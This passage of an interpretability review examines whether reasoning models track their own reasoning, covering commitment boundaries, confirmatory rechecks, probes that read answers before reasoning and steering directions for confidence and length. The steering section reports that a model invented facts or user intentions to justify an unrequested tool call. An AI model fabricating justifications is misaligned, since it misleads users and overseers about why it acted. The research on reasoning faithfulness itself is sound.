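In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning to find the point at which the answer settles. They studied three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems, keeping only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence substantially. In most traces, a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, accounted for most of that rise. On one set of maths problems, the largest rise in gpt-oss-20b's confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

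Gemma-4-26B often settled on its final answer after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before that point, the models often gave a different answer with some confidence and later dropped it, so at least some revisions were real. After it, gpt-oss-20b still hedged and rechecked often, but the answer it gave when forced to stop reasoning hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of this point depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas *Reasoning Theater* emphasizes difficulty.

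They describe the text after the boundary as having little to no influence on the answer, but one of their experiments complicates this. They altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems and forced a final answer. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of answers stayed the same, but only 72% did when they altered half. Altering the same proportions before the boundary changed more answers, leaving 61% and 27% the same, though in that condition the model no longer had the later text to use.

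So the model still drew on the later text in a substantial minority of cases, though it may only have copied an altered answer from the end of the trace. But a recheck can also leave an answer unchanged because it confirms the answer, and a different result might have changed it. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless, since they measured its effect only on a forced answer and it could have other roles, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

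### Checks that confirm

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often rechecking changes an answer. They collected 3,427 traces on maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, used a language model to find every candidate answer in each trace, and compared each candidate with the next. The answer stayed the same over 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2% of the comparisons.

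The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also counted rechecks of intermediate results and found a similar pattern, with 85–95% of rechecks confirming what the model already had.

These figures do not show that the checks are fake. An accountant who checks a correct set of books also changes nothing. Suppose that 90 of 100 first answers are right, and that checks catch six of the ten wrong ones and lead to a correction in half of those cases. The checks then detect most of the errors but improve only three answers in 100. The assumed detection and correction rates are close to those reported in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), which studied ten models working at a command line. Their checks caught 61% of wrong solutions on average,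 and the models repaired about half of the errors they detected. However, such agents can test their work by running it, which is easier than finding a mistake by rereading a proof.

Two other findings from Kang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with good checking. The pattern held on the AIME, where models typically solved between 30% and 80% of the problems and so had many wrong answers to correct. The models also produced more candidate answers on easier problems than on harder ones. We would expect the opposite if doubt about the answer triggered the rechecks. This second finding fits better with Luo and Chen's suggestion that models check out of habit after writing an answer, although a model may also have less room left for rechecking on a hard problem.

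Training on rechecks can also improve a model's first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers. Models trained on traces with six candidates were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one, given the same amount of training text. Nearly all of the improvement was in the first answer, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. A model could therefore benefit from training on text full of "let me double-check" without getting much better at checking.

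Planting errors is a better test than counting changes, because a real check should respond to errors. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 wrote "wait" much more often after a planted error than after a correct solution, which shows some sensitivity of this kind. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) put mistakes into partial solutions and found that a model trained to verify its own answers corrected them more often than the base model or one trained only to produce solutions. The ability to check evidently varies between models.

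### Decisions before the first word of reasoning

The tests so far look for an answer during the reasoning, but Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for one before the reasoning begins. They studied the yes-or-no choice of whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two sets of requests. A simple probe predicted whether the model would call a tool from its activations just before the first reasoning token. The probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set and above 0.90 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

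Some of that information may concern the request more than any decision. If a user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, a probe could detect the mismatch and correctly predict that the model will not call a tool. The probes also became less accurate about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered. Predictions made before the reasoning agreed with those made at its end over 80% of the time. That is a strong leaning, but it leaves room for nearly a fifth of the predictions to change, and unrelated guesses on a yes-or-no question often agree by chance.

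Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the signal affects the choice by steering the models along the difference between average activations in tool and no-tool cases. They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, the rates were as follows.

| Model and set of requests | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
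| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, so the effect was not just general disruption. When steering did change a choice, the reasoning trace tended to justify the new one. For example, when a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", Qwen normally explained that it could only adjust the volume. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user might want the song and that only the volume function was available, so the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

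Two language models classified these changes. Their classifications agreed for 58 When2Call traces in which steering had made Qwen add a tool call, and in 53 of these they found that Qwen had invented facts or intentions to support the call. Steering away from tools more often produced hesitation. For example, when a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally searched immediately, but with steering it questioned whether the city's name needed a state, wrote "Hmm", and asked the user for more details.

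The steering made Qwen hesitate, not the doubt about the state's name. If Qwen represented the hesitation as its own response to a missing detail, it would be making the kind of mistake the error test is meant to detect. But the trace contains only words that a hesitant person might write, and the researchers did not look for an internal representation behind them.

The experiment also does not establish that the model had decided before it started reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the request and throughout its response. The steering could have had its effect mainly when the model chose whether to call the tool. Steering only before the first reasoning token would be a more direct test.

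### From "decodable early" to "already decided"

An answer that can be predicted before the reasoning starts can still change. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using chat models without special training in reasoning. One task was to say whether a statement about history contained an anachronism. Before the models had written any reasoning, a probe separated their eventual answers almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.988 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers.

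The answer was easy to predict because the models' own reasoning rarely contradicted their first leaning, though contrary reasoning could still overturn that leaning. Cox and colleagues also doubt that the probes detect anything like "my answer is A". They think the probes more probably detect a general concept such as "impossible", from which an observer can work out the answer. Under the process test, that concept is information about the statement rather than about the model's reasoning.

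A probe for the answer, like a probe for rechecking, may only be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the candidate a model was about to name and for its final answer. They used positions where the next candidate was wrong and the right one had not yet appeared. When Qwen3.5-4B worked on artificial logic problems, the probes identified the next candidate 97% of the time and the final answer only 22% of the time. Chance was 19%.

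A second experiment gave the opposite result. It applied the kind of probe used in *Reasoning Theater* to Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on MMLU questions, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next letter. Before the trace had mentioned any option, the probe was already 40 points better than always guessing the most common letter. Han and colleagues cannot say which difference between the experiments reversed the result, but the second experiment makes it unlikely that the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* were only words the model was about to write.

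Forced answers have a different weakness, because a model made to answer will produce an answer even if it has not settled on one. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) took identical partial traces and prompted for an answer in two different wordings. Early in a trace, the answer depended on the wording, which it should not if the model had already settled on one. Even when early forced answers agreed, stopping at that point gave a correct answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model finished its reasoning.

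Information in a model's activations may be accurate yet play no part in its answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the carried digits in addition from OLMo-3's activations. Dalton tried to change one digit of the answer by replacing activations with those from a matched sum with the opposite carry. This never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs of sums, and a more elaborate method succeeded in 12.5% at best. The model may still use the carry in a form that these methods missed.

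Forced answering and probing have different weaknesses, so their agreement on MMLU-Redux is some evidence that both are right. R1 very probably leans strongly towards an answer at the start of many easy questions. It is harder to say whether the answer is fixed, because Boppana and colleagues identified their confident traces in hindsight, by requiring the probe's confidence to stay high until the end. In the Python example, 90% confidence was followed by a complete reversal. R1's probe was also well calibrated, so at 90% confidence it was wrong about one time in ten. A person with the same odds might sensibly say "let me check" and usually find nothing wrong.

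Most of these probes detect an answer, which would at best be a belief about the problem. Scalena and colleagues' probes come closer to detecting something about the reasoning itself. They classify each sentence by whether the model has no answer yet, a provisional one or its final one. The probe for gpt-oss-20b, trained on maths problems, located the commitment boundary, where the answer becomes final, to within two sentences in 92% of new maths traces and 69–97% of traces on other sets. Similar wording at the end of solutions might account for some of this, but a self-model of thought control would need the information that the answer has settled.

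The researchers suggest that if a model is aware of the boundary, stopping there should preserve its accuracy. But the researchers stopped the reasoning themselves, using a signal they had extracted. To pass the use test, the model would have to use the signal to regulate its own reasoning, for instance by ending the trace or no longer writing doubts. The models Scalena and colleagues studied often kept hedging and rechecking long after the boundary, so if they represent that the answer has settled, they make little use of that representation in deciding when to stop.

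## Activation directions for backtracking, uncertainty and reasoning mode

Probes alone cannot show whether a model uses an internal signal to regulate its reasoning, so researchers use steering. They have found activation directions that make reasoning models backtrack more or less, express more or less doubt, and stop sooner or later after reaching an answer.

### Computing and adding a direction

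Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose that just before three rechecks, a model's activations are (4, 3), (6, 2) and (5, 4), and that at three positions where it carries on, they are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3). The means of the two groups are (5, 3) and (2, 2), so the difference-in-means direction is

*d* = (5, 3) − (2, 2) = (3, 1)

Suppose the model has just written the correct answer, 75, and its activations are (2, 1). Adding *d* gives (5, 2), and subtracting it gives (−1, 0). If later layers set the probability of "Wait" to σ(first number − second number − 2), that probability is about 27% without steering, 73% with *d* added and 5% with *d* subtracted.

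The method captures every average difference between the two groups, so if the second number only measures how late in the trace a position comes, *d* partly reflects that too. Two directions can also have the same effect even when they are at right angles. In the example, adding (1, 0) or (0, −1) makes "Wait" more likely by the same amount.

Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when *u* and *v* point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), it is 6/10, or 0.6.

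### Directions for kinds of reasoning step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for such directions in three distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They collected traces for 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to creative problems, and had GPT-4o sort the text into six kinds of behaviour: restating the task, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. One task was a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). GPT-4o labelled "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty, and a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" as backtracking.

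For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. The activation at the preceding token should capture the model's shift towards the behaviour. But the average also reflects the wording of the passages, so a backtracking direction may partly represent the word "wait". They used the layer where they estimated each direction most affected the model's next-token predictions, avoiding early layers where directions resembled individual tokens.

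In steering tests on 50 new tasks, adding the directions for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the share of text showing each behaviour, and subtracting them reduced it. This is causal evidence, although GPT-4o again labelled the text and sometimes made mistakes.

The uncertainty and backtracking directions were moderately similar, which makes sense if models often express doubt before they change approach. Venhoff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two are fundamentally different mechanisms. Being able to steer each behaviour with its own direction does not show this, because steering towards uncertainty might also produce backtracking.

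### A direction that the base model already has

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backtracking direction does more than promote the word "wait". Using one of the same distilled models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they computed directions from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. This is usually the start of the previous sentence, before the model has written any "wait". These directions steered the model better than directions computed where the backtracking started.

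They also computed a direction from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, by running it on the same traces. Adding this direction to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as well as adding the reasoning model's own direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large are usually close to 0. Neither direction induced any backtracking in the base model.

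The logit lens shows which words a direction promotes by multiplying it by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for each token. The base model's direction did not promote "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. Ward and colleagues conclude that the direction represents something more abstract, though they do not know what, and that reasoning training has connected it to backtracking.

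The direction had a larger effect than the alternatives tested, such as random noise or a direction for deduction. But noise also made the model write "wait" noticeably more often, in text that still made sense. Perhaps the noise caused small mistakes that the model then caught. A rise in "wait" after steering is therefore weak evidence about a particular direction unless researchers compare it with the effect of noise of similar strength.

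The direction also worked poorly as a probe for backtracking. It was active through much of the trace, including where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes inactive where the model did backtrack. Ward and colleagues, who studied only one reasoning model, suggest that the direction is one of several signals that trigger backtracking.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown with an explicit backtracking command. By the end of a trace, probes could separate successful attempts from failures with a score of about 0.94, where chance is 0.5. Yet none of the directions the researchers built from such information consistently improved the model's reasoning. A model may therefore contain a signal that its reasoning is on track, even if there is no simple way to use that signal to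 improve that reasoning.

### Learning when to use an ability

Ward and colleagues' result suggests that reasoning training can attach new behaviour to representations a base model already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning abilities it already has.

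They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, based on its activations. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards what the reasoning model would write. They then combined the two models into a hybrid, which writes each token as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the program writes that token.
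3. If they disagree, the program uses the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of step.
4. It adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, with a small network setting the strength, and the base model then writes the token.

The result is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes, (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base). The table shows MATH500 accuracy for five of the nine pairs tested.

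| Reasoning model and training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
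| QwQ-32B, both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of maths problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the program steered only about 5–12% of the tokens. In two of these pairs, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28%. With random vectors, the hybrids did worse than the base model alone.

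This supports the idea of a reasoning mode, in which a model draws on abilities that its base version has but seldom uses. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) adds some support, finding that training a single vector at one layer often recovered a substantial fraction of the gain from full reasoning training.

However, the hybrid relies on the reasoning model at every token, so the timing of each step can depend on everything that model has computed about the problem so far. The experiment shows that the base models can carry out many of the steps when something else triggers them, but it doesn't show that the right timing is simple to determine.

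The poor result for the distilled Llama fits Ward and colleagues' experiment, in which the base model had a representation connected with backtracking, but steering the model along that direction did not make it backtrack. Gandhi and colleagues likewise found few reasoning habits in a smaller Llama before training.

The hybrids worked best for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, yet Kou and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter version almost never writes the self-directing phrase "wait". That model can therefore enter reasoning mode without writing the word.

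Ordinary traces also provide some evidence about timing. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left the amount of backtracking in a small reasoning model almost unchanged, at about 24 instances per trace. But backtracking in failed attempts fell from 31.4 to 27.7 instances, and the paper concludes that it had shifted towards problems the model could solve. We would expect this if training taught the model when to backtrack, although some of the shift may have occurred because the model now solved different problems.

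### Proposing the same answer again

Cheng and colleagues studied what a model does just after reaching an answer, when it can either stop or reconsider. They collected traces from three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled Qwen) on five sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions. They used a language model to find answer proposals, which are sentences where the reasoning model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop.

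In about 87% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, often more than once. Models proposed an answer about eight times per run on average across all runs, and about six times in runs with a single distinct answer, as calculated from the paper's figures. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the next word was a backtracking word such as "wait" or "but" more than half the time.

To find a direction for confidence, the researchers interrupted the trace after each proposal, added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and recorded the probability the model gave each digit. The stated confidence is the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities, Σ *k p*(*k*). For example, probabilities of 30% for 7, 50% for 8 and 20% for 9 give a stated confidence of 7.9. The confidence direction is the mean activation when stated confidence is high minus the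 mean activation when it is low.

They also computed a commitment direction by subtracting the mean activation at proposals in the middle of a trace from the mean at final proposals. They then steered the models along each direction at a single token and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word, along with the models' stated confidence.

| Model and direction | Change in backtracking probability: subtracted / added | Change in stated confidence: subtracted / added |
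|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, confidence | +36 / −22 points | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3, commitment | +26 / −30 points | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3, confidence | +42 / −22 points | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3, commitment | +40 / −24 points | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, confidence | +40 / −34 points | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, commitment | +43 / −38 points | −0.3 / +0.3 |

Cheng and colleagues computed the confidence direction from answers to a question about confidence, but it changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did. The commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. Adding the confidence direction could not raise stated confidence much either, because stated confidence was often already close to the maximum of 9.

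The two directions are almost at right angles (average cosine similarity 0.028), but both can affect the same word in different ways, as in the two-number example. In Olmo 3, the logit lens associates one end of the confidence direction with words such as "flawless" and the other with words such as "questionable". The commitment direction promotes the start of the marker that ends the reasoning, and its opposite promotes "However" and "But". The commitment direction therefore seems to act on the words that continue or end a trace, and the confidence direction on something closer to an assessment of the answer.

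Cheng and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. The first is that the confidence direction might only represent how likely a backtracking word is. A direction they built from that probability changed backtracking more than either of the other directions but had little effect on stated confidence. The second is that the confidence direction might represent how late in the trace a proposal comes. When they rebuilt it from high- and low-confidence groups matched for position, it kept 89% of its effect on backtracking.

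### Effects on whole traces

Changing the next word may not change the rest of the trace, so Cheng and colleagues also steered continuously after a proposal. Adding the confidence direction after proposals in the middle of a trace shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens and reduced the number of further proposals by 4.18. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less at the steering strengths they selected.

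Subtracting twice as much of the direction in Qwen 3 lengthened the text after these proposals by nearly 20,000 tokens and reduced overall accuracy by 41 points.

The researchers also added a small amount of the direction, starting when the model began reasoning. This shortened responses by 8–20%, depending on the model, and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When they waited until the model had written 5,000 tokens, responses were 3–10% shorter and accuracy changed by −0.7 to +0.4 points. They suggest that adding confidence too early makes a model overlook steps where reconsidering would help.

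Steering along this direction strongly affects how much a model rechecks but has little effect on how well the rechecking works. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on problems that the same model had answered correctly at some point. The models went on to give the right answer in 16–17% of continuations without steering, and in 18–19% when steering lowered their confidence.

Steering can directly produce self-directing phrases. In one example, the distilled Qwen had correctly worked out that someone paid $155 for lunch, and without steering it gave that answer and stopped. When the researchers steered it toward lower confidence, it went back over the same problem and wrote "Wait, hold on, let me think again".

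They also compared steering with rewording the trace. They took proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word and replaced them with confident ones, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X". This hardly changed the probability of backtracking in two models and lowered it by 6 points in the third. Adding the confidence direction at the last token of the original sentence lowered it by 48 to 71 points. The decision to recheck therefore depends on more than the wording of the last sentence.

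Adding a confident sentence after the proposed answer made models stop reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did. Part of this effect came from repeating the answer, because adding "So the answer is X" also made models stop more often. These results suggest that control signals and self-instruction both affect when a model stops.

### A control signal linked to self-report

Cheng and colleagues' experiments are good evidence for a control signal, because raising or lowering one internal state changes both how confident a model says it is and how much it rechecks. The change in stated confidence distinguishes this signal from a switch that only controls how often the model writes "wait". The commitment direction could be such a switch, since it changes backtracking but barely changes stated confidence.

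Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a similar link in models' decisions about whether to answer a question. They gave language models factual questions with four possible answers and the option of not answering. Steering Google's Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence made it decline less often, and steering it towards low confidence made it decline more often. In all four models they analysed, a model's stated confidence also helped predict which questions it would decline, even after accounting for its answer probabilities.

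However, the steering result partly follows from the method, because Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. Steering with a direction computed from that gap could change how often the model declines even if the direction doesn't represent confidence itself. Cheng and colleagues' direction doesn't have this problem, because they computed it without using information about backtracking.

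A different weakness in their evidence is that, without steering, stated confidence was only weakly related to whether a model stopped. The rank correlation was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within runs, where 0 means no relation. Because most proposals are not final, the highest possible values were about 0.59 and 0.57, but the observed correlations are low even compared with those. When the final answer was wrong, the correlation across proposals was practically zero.

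The internal direction did better in two models. On a smaller test set with equal numbers of final and other proposals, the correlation between its activity and stopping was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3. The correlation was zero in the distilled Qwen, although the direction's activity still tracked the probability of a backtracking word. Cheng and colleagues note that the first two models were trained with reinforcement learning and the third was not, but three models are too few to show that this caused the difference.

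Models also sometimes stop without being confident, remarking that they have spent long enough on the problem, so confidence is only one influence on stopping. The single-token experiments added a vector about as large as the activations themselves, which may be far larger than anything a model produces on its own. Steering shows that the direction can control backtracking, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that models may not normally use it to that extent.

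The direction may also partly represent hedging in the model's own text, since a proposal that begins "I'm confident that" probably leads to higher stated confidence than one that begins "maybe". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) avoided this problem by using answers only a few tokens long, with no words such as "maybe" or "probably". Cheng and colleagues used proposals from ordinary reasoning traces, where such words are common.

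*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether stated confidence falls after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in two models that answer questions about images. It did not systematically fall, and in one of the models it changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. This is mainly evidence against the idea that a model becomes less confident because it has written "wait". A loss of confidence could still produce the word if it happened before the word appeared.

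Representing confidence in an answer is not the same as representing oneself as directing thought. The state behind a low rating could mean only "75 may be wrong". The process test requires a state with content like "I am going back over the addition", and none of these experiments isolates one. Raising confidence changes whether the model continues, but not whether it rechecks the units or the tens. Activation directions that lengthen or shorten reasoning have the same limitation.

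The word "my" in the confidence question is not evidence that the model represents itself either. The researchers wrote the phrase "My confidence in this answer", and the model only had to supply a digit.

### Whose doubt do the directions represent?

The ownership test would measure whether these directions respond differently to the model's own doubts and to someone else's. Venhoff, Ward, Cheng and their respective colleagues did not make that comparison, but Ward and colleagues' experiment provides relevant evidence. They derived a direction from the base model's activations as it read traces written by a different model, and that direction could still make the reasoning model backtrack. A representation that arises from reading another system's work could mean something like "this line of argument is in trouble", whoever is making the argument, and is unlikely to mean "I am about to reconsider".

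Research on emotion gives an example of such a general representation affecting a model's own behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. When Claude then chose between activities, steering with the "blissful" direction on the words describing an activity made Claude favour it more, and steering with the "hostile" direction made Claude favour it less.

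The emotion directions came from text about fictional characters but changed Claude's own choices. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, they represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and do not by themselves track what any particular character feels, including the assistant that Claude plays. A doubt direction could likewise represent doubt in general and prompt a recheck whenever the model is the one reasoning.

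Language models can distinguish between different minds in some tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes probes that separately read, from two small models, a story character's beliefs and what the reader knows to be true. But a model can distinguish a character from a reader without identifying either as itself. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models playing a team game were right about a teammate's knowledge 95.0% of the time, but about their own only 61.5% of the time.

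If a model's confidence depended on private information about its own reasoning, its activations should predict its errors better than another model's activations do. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found no such advantage for mathematical reasoning on full test sets, and little for factual questions. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. Much of a model's confidence may therefore reflect how hard the question is, which another model can predict just as well. This evidence is not decisive, because models often fail on the same questions, which could hide a smaller private signal.

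Models respond differently to errors from different sources. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from someone else. Models wrote 179.5% more correction words, such as "wait", in response to the external errors on one set of maths problems, and 73.6% more on another set. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the models failed to correct such errors in their own output 64.5% of the time on average, and adding "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%.

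A model is more likely to correct an error in a user's message than one in its own answer, though one might expect the reverse of a system that monitors its own thinking especially closely. The difference may come from the form of the conversation, since the model replies to a user's message but continues its own answer.

Steering could test more directly whether an uncertainty direction represents the model's own doubt or doubt in general. Researchers could steer the model toward lower confidence only while it reads a student's solution, then ask it how sure the student seems and how sure it is of its own answer to another problem. If both ratings fell, the direction would represent doubt in general, even though it can make the model write "let me think again".

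## How models set and track the length of their reasoning

Length is a more promising place than confidence to look for part of a self-model, because a signal for how long the model's reasoning trace will be, or how much of it remains, would concern the model's own reasoning. A signal of doubt could concern anyone's answer. Researchers can predict both total and remaining length from activations, but it is harder to tell whether those activations represent the reasoning or only the problem.

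### Predicting length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict the length of a reasoning trace before the model starts writing it. They gave reasoning models maths questions at five levels of difficulty and recorded the activations *h* at the marker that opens the reasoning. They fitted a linear probe, *ŷ* = *w·h* + *b*, where *ŷ* is the predicted number of reasoning tokens, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the questions.

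The correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 in all six models: QwQ-32B and five models trained on R1's traces (four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion). One of the Qwen models had a correlation of 0.84, which means that the predictions account for about 70% of the variation in length. The correlations are high partly because the questions included both easy and hard ones, and lengths that differ widely are easier to predict.

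Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how long to reason, but the probe cannot detect a plan for a particular run. Before the first reasoning token, a model's activations are the same every time it receives the same prompt, so the probe's prediction is the same too. Yet *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that trace length varies substantially between runs on the same problem, and that replacing the first token with one associated with shorter reasoning shortens the trace. At best, the probe predicts how long the model usually reasons on such a question, and random sampling determines the rest.

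### Adding and subtracting a length direction

The same researchers computed a vector for each difficulty level from 2 to 5 by subtracting the mean activation for level 1 questions, the easiest, from the mean for that level. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, although some of this agreement comes from subtracting the same level 1 mean each time. Their magnitude grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models wrote.

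Sheng and colleagues averaged the four directions and added the result, multiplied by a strength λ, at every layer and position. These are the effects on reasoning tokens and accuracy for the science questions in GPQA Diamond:

| Model | λ = −0.2 | No steering | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022; 5.7% | 6,998; 33.9% | 7,876; 40.2% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886; 15.4% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,927; 51.6% | 5,137; 50.2% |
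| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266; 17.4% | 5,881; 55.8% | 6,810; 59.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490; 48.4% | 8,088; 60.6% | 8,763; 60.2% | 9,863; 55.9% |

Subtracting the direction shortened the traces of all four models. Adding it lengthened the traces of three models but shortened those of the 14-billion-parameter model. Strong subtraction lowered the three distilled models' scores below the 25% or so expected from guessing on these questions, so it must have done more than shorten their reasoning. Sheng and colleagues did not test random directions for comparison.

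Longer reasoning sometimes improved accuracy. On three sets of maths problems, adding a moderate amount of the direction raised average accuracy by between half a percentage point and a little over two points, depending on the model. However, when the smallest model had to predict what a piece of code would do, steering its reasoning from 4,682 to 10,482 tokens cut its accuracy from 8.7% to 0.8%. Sheng and colleagues found that in very long responses, the model tended to stop following its instructions or reach the length limit.

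On an easy problem, steering can greatly shorten a model's reasoning without changing its answer. Asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B without steering grouped the numbers in pairs, got −50, and then confirmed it by several other methods, using 2,253 tokens. With steering, it grouped the numbers in pairs, gave −50 and stopped within a few sentences.

The direction works at least partly through the marker that ends the reasoning. Subtracting the direction raises the marker's logit, and adding the direction lowers it. Sheng and colleagues also report that adding the direction raises the logit of "Wait", but the changes they list are smaller than one ten-millionth. The direction therefore seems to affect when reasoning stops, with little direct effect on the self-directing word "Wait".

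### How far one direction goes

Later work on shortening traces suggests that a single length direction is a fair approximation within a limited range. In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that weak steering often left the length unchanged, strong steering made models repeat themselves, and no one setting was best for every model. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that length changed smoothly at moderate strengths, and that accuracy changed by only about 1% at the lower end of that range. Beyond that range the model fell into loops, so the added tokens contained no further reasoning.

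Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* that linear steering, which adds one vector to the activations, only moves their average from that of wordy reasoning to that of concise reasoning. They trained a small network to vary the size and direction of the shift for each activation. The shifted activations matched those from concise reasoning about 5.4 times better than linearly steered ones did, and the models needed fewer tokens for comparable accuracy. But wordy and concise traces differ in content as well as length, so we can't infer from the better match how a model represents length itself.

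### Planned length or difficulty?

Sheng and colleagues built their direction from hard and easy questions, so it may represent only that a question is hard. The steering results don't rule this out, because if adding the direction makes the model represent a question as harder, we would expect it to reason for longer. A direction can also change the length of reasoning without representing it, as Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction shows.

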